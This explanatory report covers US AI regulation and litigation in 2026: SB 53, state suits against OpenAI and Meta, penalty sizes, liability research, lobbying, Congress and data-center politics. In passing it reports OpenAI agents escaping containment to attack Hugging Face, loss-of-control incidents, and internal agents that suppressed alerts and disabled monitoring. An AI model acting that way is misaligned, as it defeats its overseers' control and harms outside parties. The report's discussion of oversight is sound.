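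The amount was so large because Congress set a range of copyright damages for each work infringed. The owner of a registered work can collect at least $750, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving any loss. For 480,000 books, that comes to between $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid a jury trial. SB 53 provides no comparable awards.

Legal risk apparently changed Anthropic's behavior before the writers sued. Alsup wrote that the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". By early 2024 it was planning to buy printed books in bulk and scan them. This is some of the best evidence that the law can deter an AI developer, but it concerns where Anthropic got its data. The ruling left the company free to train on the books it bought.

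### Safety plans under SB 53

Developers were publishing safety plans before SB 53. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the law did make companies think about which promises they want to be legally bound by.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Keeping the two separate lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary policy than the law requires. It also makes the voluntary policy easier to weaken, and by March 2026 Anthropic had reworked one of that policy's main commitments.

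In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The group could find the possible violation because the framework was public, but only the attorney general could ask a judge to interpret the wording.

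### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, 2026, according to Axios. For two weeks it stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

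No statute or court order required either pause. Florida had sued in June, but it did not ask a judge to stop development of new models until September 28, eight days into the second pause. California served its investigative subpoena in October and sued in November. By then OpenAI had also promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving agents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

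The incidents themselves are the simplest explanation. Liability may also have played a part, because after the Hugging Face attack it would have been much harder to argue that another break-in was unforeseeable. Only OpenAI's internal records could show how much liability mattered.

### The Meta settlement

The closest precedent for the states' suits against OpenAI is their case against Meta, in which attorneys general used consumer protection law to challenge a product's effects on children. They sued in 2023, and the trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. They settled eight days later, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

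Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block their use between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also stop showing minors how many likes a post has, offer them a feed that does not use their personal data, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that some of these changes would have been hard to get through legislation.

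The settlement also deals with the problem of restricting one company while its competitors carry on. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit for Meta's users falls to one hour and the nighttime block grows to nine hours. Meta would also owe another $5 billion, on top of at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. An attorney general could use the same structure with OpenAI, with stricter testing rules that take effect once Anthropic and Google agree to them.

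Meta can easily afford the guaranteed payments, which average $1.2 billion a year, about 2% of the roughly $60 billion profit that Fortune (2026) reports for 2025. The required changes to its apps may cost it more if they lead teenagers to use the apps less.

Critics disagree about whether the states asked for too much or too little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that everyone, including adults, will have to go through age estimation and that teenagers will mostly have to go through their parents to change their settings (EFF (2026)). New Mexico refused to join the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says the deal leaves out protections for children that the state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

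New Mexico's own case took almost as long. The state sued on December 5, 2023, and got its nuisance judgment on August 6, 2026 (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million a jury ordered in March, and to change its platforms under court supervision for five years, as the state announced in *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*.

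If the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 need as long as the coalition that sued Meta, they will get a result around the summer of 2029. That may be soon enough to change how ChatGPT treats children, but it is too late to affect the models OpenAI is training now.

### How big a penalty could be

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to International Business Times UK. If a judge counted each of the 80 reported loss-of-control incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the total would still be only $3.5 million.

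The claim that OpenAI misled the public could be worth far more. If its statements misled ten million Californians and the judge counted each person once, the maximum would be $25 billion against a single defendant.

Courts have usually counted people or messages in deception cases. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard false statements, however many that person heard. In a later case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found 275,195 violations of two statutes, based partly on printed marketing material sent to California. The judge imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each violation, nearly $344 million in total (Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*). An appeals court upheld more than $300 million of it (Tushnet, 2022, *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties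 against J&J on appeal*).

A large number of violations does not always lead to a large penalty, because the judge sets the amount for each one. In a case about a private university's recruiting, the penalty was $9 for each misleading sales call, though the total still came to $22 million (Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC*).

New Mexico is the most extreme example. In the March child safety verdict, the jury counted 37,500 users twice, once for each kind of violation, and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation (Prokop 2026, *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*). In September, another jury found that Facebook's statements about privacy and content had broken the state's consumer law 43,899,720 times, which allowed a penalty of up to $219.5 billion (Hendricks 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). That is roughly 20 violations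 for each of the state's 2.1 million or so residents. In October, the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

The table applies these rates to ten million misled users and one defendant.

| Rate per violation | Total for ten million users |
|---|---|
| $2,500, the California maximum | $25 billion |
| $1,250, as in the Johnson & Johnson case | $12.5 billion |
| $570, as in the Facebook case | $5.7 billion |
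| $9, as in the university case | $90 million |

The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), a lobby group that wants to limit lawsuits, calls this kind of penalty "unpredictable and near limitless". That unpredictability is also a problem for deterrence, because a company that might owe $90 million or $25 billion for the same statements has little idea how much to spend on avoiding them. Collecting the penalty also takes time. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Torrez expects Meta's appeal to last two or three years, though the penalty grows by 15% interest a year in the meantime.

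Investors did not seem worried by the ruling. Meta's shares rose 2% afterward, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The rise does not prove the penalty was harmless, since the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and investors might have feared a larger penalty.

The fines in the new AI statutes are small compared with developers' revenue. A company at the RAISE Act's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so if obeying the law delayed its sales by a day, paying the $1 million fine for a first violation would be cheaper. The fine alone gives the company little reason to obey, though breaking the law openly would also risk its reputation.

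### Whether liability makes people more careful

Economists have found conflicting evidence from other fields on whether the threat of damages makes people more careful. Their studies often compare states that weakened liability with states that did not.

In medicine, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that had directly limited malpractice liability, compared with other states. The limits had no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering extra care to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that doctors spent 5% less on hospital care for active-duty soldiers, who cannot sue over treatment at military hospitals, and the soldiers did no worse. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patients became less safe in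 five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005.

The evidence on driving is also mixed. Under no-fault laws, injured people collect from their own insurer and often cannot sue the other driver. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated from 1970–1998 data on every state that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%. David Loughran of RAND, a research institute, found no significant effect in 2001.

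Product liability has sometimes reduced safety, the opposite of what its supporters expect. A 1994 federal law protected makers of small airplanes from most lawsuits once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that losing the right to sue was associated with a 13.6% lower chance of an accident, because owners flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired older planes. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied accidental deaths other than traffic deaths between 1981 and 2000, and linked several limits on lawsuits, including limits on product liability, to fewer deaths. They suggested that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper.

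Liability is more likely to influence AI developers than these studies suggest, for two reasons. Insurers pay most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium often depends little on that doctor's own record, whereas a large AI company may pay much of a judgment itself. Pilots can also protect themselves by flying more carefully, but Hugging Face could not control how OpenAI tested its agents. Liability should therefore do the most good when a developer harms strangers. It should do less when a chatbot's user could also have prevented the harm, and least for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

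The best-known evidence for disclosure laws is weaker than it first appeared. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues traced the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had made admissions unusually high before the grades were introduced. Diners can read a letter grade in a window and choose another restaurant, but few ChatGPT users will read a safety framework, so disclosure by AI developers has to work mainly through journalists, researchers and officials.

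### Whether the law makes companies more guarded

Lawsuits might also lead companies to write less down. The cases against Meta made thousands of internal documents public, and a researcher quoted in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) says the documents will help lawmakers write better policy. But other companies can see that Meta's internal studies of harm became evidence against it. In 2025 current and former Meta employees told Congress that, after earlier leaks, the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing the research.

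OpenAI now faces the same incentive to disclose less. In early October 2026 it reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California's complaint cites both, according to the Associated Press, so the state would have had less to cite if OpenAI had kept quiet.

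Johnson & Johnson made a related argument when it asked the US Supreme Court to review its penalty, saying that severe fines risked discouraging protected speech (Johnson & Johnson (2022)). The Court declined to hear the case. The argument applies better to open discussion of risks than to marketing. Bonta accuses OpenAI of promising more safety than it delivered, and a company can avoid that charge by making accurate promises.

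Being open about mistakes does not always lead to more lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the program may not explain the whole drop. Quick payment also made suing less attractive, and a developer that only publishes its failures does not offer it.

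SB 53's reporting duties limit how secretive a large developer can be. But a law that punishes a company for the problems it finds in its own systems can discourage it from looking for them.

### The data that would settle it

OpenAI's 80 incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests it ran. That number would suggest careless containment if it came from a thousand runs, but it might be a good record for ten million. If every frontier developer reported its incidents and agent runs each month using the same definitions, researchers could see whether OpenAI's incident rate fell after California sued, and whether it fell faster than at Anthropic and Google. The comparison would probably understate the lawsuit's effect, because the other companies also fear being sued.

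Researchers will find it harder to measure the effect of the statutes. The malpractice studies could compare states that changed their laws with states that did not, but the California, New York and Illinois laws each cover practically every major frontier developer. The best comparison may be between companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but few companies are close to it.

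For chatbots, a useful starting point is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Monthly figures by age, and the share of those conversations in which ChatGPT responded unsafely, would show whether the parental controls had helped. The company's internal messages could show whether it had planned the controls before the Raines sued, and a trial is more likely than a settlement to make those messages public.

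Researchers can already test whether disclosure laws make companies more guarded by comparing each company's safety framework before and after SB 53 took effect and counting the promises specific enough for an outsider to check. If that number fell while the documents grew longer, the most likely explanation would be that the companies' lawyers had made the promises vaguer.

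## Does public opinion become law?

A legislature could require developers to make specific promises in their safety plans instead of vague ones, and most Americans would probably approve. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%, with large majorities in both parties. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

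Support for a particular bill is much harder to measure because it depends on how the pollster describes the bill. In August 2024, two groups polled Californians about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate precautions. It found 70% in favor and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". It found 28% in favor and 46% against. Few voters follow a state bill closely, so many respondents were probably reacting to the description.

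### How much AI weighed on the 2026 vote

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six percent said they would oppose a new data center in their own community. Two-thirds of voters in the poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

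It is less clear what the 56% wanted. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question as covering both AI and data centers, in which case a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of a model could have given the same answer. An issue can also be a major factor in someone's vote without deciding it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The economy, fuel prices and corruption mattered more to voters overall.

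People are more willing to act on some AI harms than others. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms and measured their willingness to act on each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. If Americans respond similarly, this would help explain why data centers became an election issue before the testing of unreleased models did.

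### When opinion moves policy

Political scientists disagree about how often the public gets what it wants. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with later changes in policy. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

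J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same data in 2017. Middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and when they disagreed, the affluent side won only 53% of the time. Popular proposals often fail regardless of how much more influence the affluent have, and that finding matters more for AI because supporters of regulation want change.

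Public opinion appears more likely to become law when voters are paying attention to the issue. Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that business usually won when voters were not paying attention, because legislators then relied on its expertise, and that its advantage shrank once the public cared. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often when the issue was prominent.

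Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and its success. Most of the issues ended with no change in policy, which benefits companies that prefer the current rules.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Eight members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto it, arguing that it focused on hypothetical disasters and ignored existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told The New Republic (*The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*) that members of Congress had never before lobbied against one of his bills. Supporters included Elon Musk, and Anthropic wrote that the amended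 bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's legislature has not overridden one since around 1980.

Newsom then appointed three experts to advise on a replacement. They included Tino Cuéllar, who had helped propose a national registry of models, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose AI startup had Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. The experts' report informed SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

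The replacement has the same purpose as SB 1047, but it does not make developers liable for catastrophes or require particular safety tests, the two features that the institute's poll question described. The majority in that poll got a law on the subject it cared about, but without the provisions that would have bound companies most. The industry helped turn a safety law into a disclosure law, though it did not prevent regulation in California.

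### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado shows that lobbying can weaken a law after a governor signs it. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and they later replaced it.

The consumer advocate MacCleery wrote in March that the rewrite of Colorado's AI law removed the duty of care, the ban on algorithmic discrimination and the impact assessments (*America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, 2026). More than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to weaken the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The new law mainly requires companies to give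 people notice. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

Polis had asked legislators to revise the law when he signed it, so lobbyists do not deserve all the credit or blame for the revision. One of the law's architects, Manny Rutinel, won a seat in Congress in November after making his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

In Utah, the White House opposed a frontier AI bill similar to SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote the bill, and it cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote. On February 12 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in a June primary and won with 69.5% of the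 vote. The bill may not be why he won, but supporting it did not stop him from winning.

Industry groups also lose, as when Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto it. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. It mainly complains that companies face too many different rules. It estimates that a single national standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

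### Lobbying and campaign money

Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing for a freeze on AI development, found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025. Many represented companies that use AI, and not all of them opposed regulation. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying that year across all subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

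The companies and their investors spent far more on the 2026 elections. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. AI money supported both sides, because Anthropic and Dario Amodei helped fund a group that wants stricter rules. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit, which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

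| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Funders | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other technology investors |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's success rate of about 85% is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

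White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The Democratic wave explains much of this, so the losses do not prove that technology money hurt the candidates it supported.

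Both AI groups spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost in June. The race made other politicians aware that regulating AI might hurt them politically. It also caused trouble for the industry's side, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

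Campaign spending does not guarantee a politician's support. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then endorsed state AI regulation. But opponents of regulation don't need every candidate they back, because a bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and they can stop it at any of these stages.

### Anthropic's draft bill

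Companies can also draft legislation. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, publish findings and get independent evaluations. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company said the bill would also let the government block the most dangerous models.

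Using that power would be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The judge could decide without deferring to the department, but would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer and its users. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. If enacted, that provision could have ended the suit for a freeze on AI development that the nonprofits filed in a California court four weeks later.

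Anthropic had its own reasons for wanting a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June without going to a judge. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but more than other frontier companies had offered.

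Within four days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part overriding state law, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This fits Culpepper's account of business and public attention. Anthropic controlled the drafting while the text was private, and it began to make concessions once critics could read it. But the critics were mostly specialists in AI policy, and ordinary voters would have had trouble spotting the problem with the clause on state courts.

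### Congress after the midterms

The Republican-led House moved slowly on AI. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that up to eight committees would have had to consider. They split it up, and eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by September 17. That week 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reported. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

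Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and will take control on January 3, 2027. A Minnesota recount gave them their 260th House seat on December 3, and their House majority will be their largest since the 1990 election (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*). Two Louisiana seats go to run-offs on December 12, and CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that Republicans are favored in both. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them.

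| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 260 of 435 | 56 of 100 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority |
| Republican votes needed to pass it | None | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed to override | 30 | 11 |

These numbers assume that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. Winning over four Republican senators looks possible, because Senate Republicans do not always side with the industry. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Overriding a veto would require about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators to vote against their own party's president.

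President Trump has said that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, so he might veto any strong bill. Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump can be persuaded. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders told NPR (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

Senate Democrats could avoid the 60-vote rule by putting AI provisions in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the rules for those bills exclude provisions that are not mainly about the budget. They could also attach AI rules to a bill the president wants, such as the annual defense bill. He could not veto the AI rules without vetoing the whole bill, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

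Democrats also have to agree among themselves. They are planning many bills on AI and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), and several committees could claim jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own authority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee. Schumer has not taken a position on that proposal.

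On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would require more kinds of incidents to be reported to the government and let stricter state laws stand. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A stronger bill might satisfy the House's new majority, but losing Obernolte, its Republican co-author, would make it harder to win the four Senate Republicans it needs. The bill expires with the current Congress, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it in January.

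It will also compete with a bill on testing and audits that Representative Ted Lieu is drafting. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he also wants Congress to pass, before January, his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

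The new majority's committee chairs can open investigations without the president's approval. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) predicts that Democrats will lead every panel that can issue subpoenas. A subpoena could get internal records from OpenAI years before a lawsuit would, though it cannot make a company change its tests.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas, two of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October. The winners can pursue those suits more aggressively, settle them or drop them without a legislature's approval.

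### Data centers and local votes

People can oppose a data center through local zoning rules, without a new AI law. A builder usually needs the city or county to rezone land or issue a special permit, and local officials normally have to hold a public hearing first. Residents can speak at the hearing, vote the officials out, or sue over a mistake in the procedure. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for about 37 data centers, because the county had not given the public proper notice.

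Opponents have stopped many data center projects this way. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, counted at least 25 that builders canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Data Center Watch, which tracks the campaigns, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Its total was about $156 billion for all of 2025 and $130 billion for the first three months of 2026. Data Center Watch's totals overstate the effect on construction because they combine canceled projects with delayed ones and rely on the prices builders announced.

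In November, voters in ten states voted directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Free Press Journal, which cites Ballotpedia and CNBC. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker listed 33 restrictive measures as passing or leading, with about a dozen not yet counted. The measures ranged from bans to advisory votes that officials can ignore.

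PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". During the campaign he said Texas would stop issuing new data center permits, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030.

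Congress acted faster on data centers than on frontier models, though not entirely as opponents wanted. On December 1 the House gave final approval to a permitting bill that senators had unveiled in September. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported it partly because it would make data center operators pay for the extra electricity capacity they need, according to *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026).

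The bill also speeds up federal reviews and limits when opponents can challenge project approvals in court, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). It passed 249 to 176 in the House and 62 to 33 in the Senate, so a divided Congress can get 60 Senate votes when industry groups want a bill. President Trump has said he will sign it. The changes apply to federal approvals, so a city council can still refuse to rezone land.

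A local refusal often moves a data center instead of stopping it. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large complex that needed to join the city to get city water. The builder redesigned the cooling system to use less water and kept pursuing the same site, outside the city limits. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect more projects to shift to other states, and many doubt that slower construction will reduce demand for AI computing.

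If enough places refuse data centers, training could become slower and more expensive. If local opposition left a developer with a fifth less computing power than it had planned for, a 100-day training run would take 125 days, unless the developer kept to its schedule by giving its customers less computing power. The delay would slow careful and careless companies alike and would not change the model.

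Zoning powers come from state law and cover land use, so officials can limit a building's noise, water use and size. A county that refused a permit because of how a tenant tests its models would probably lose in court. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from computers that were already running, so a vote against the next data center would not have changed how OpenAI contained them.

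## Would state laws survive federal preemption and constitutional challenge?

A state legislature, unlike a county zoning board, can regulate how a company contains its AI agents. But Congress can override a state law, and a federal judge can block one that violates the Constitution. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried both.

### What it takes to override a state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly in a statute. Judges can also infer preemption when federal rules leave states no room to regulate, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

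A federal agency can preempt state law too, but only on subjects Congress has given it power over. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2018, it also tried to bar states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court threw out that ban in 2019 because the commission had just disclaimed the authority the ban required.

An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, because it directs federal officials and does not bind states. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not conflict with a federal one.

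### From a moratorium to a federal minimum

Supporters of federal preemption first tried a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which they put in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

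President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law.

Under the same order, the Commerce Department was to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. He would have had a good argument, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to make the conditions on federal money clear before states accept it, and Congress created this program to pay for internet connections.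 Still, a legislature that needs the money might drop an AI bill before any judge rules.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress to preempt state AI rules. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill on June 4. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* explains that a state could not have required testing before a model's release.

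Trahan's office listed the laws the draft would affect, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. It would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in all three states, though the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version.

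That version was stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. It would have required audits every six months, while Illinois will require them yearly. But it would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The federal duties and the freeze would both have expired after three years unless Congress extended them.

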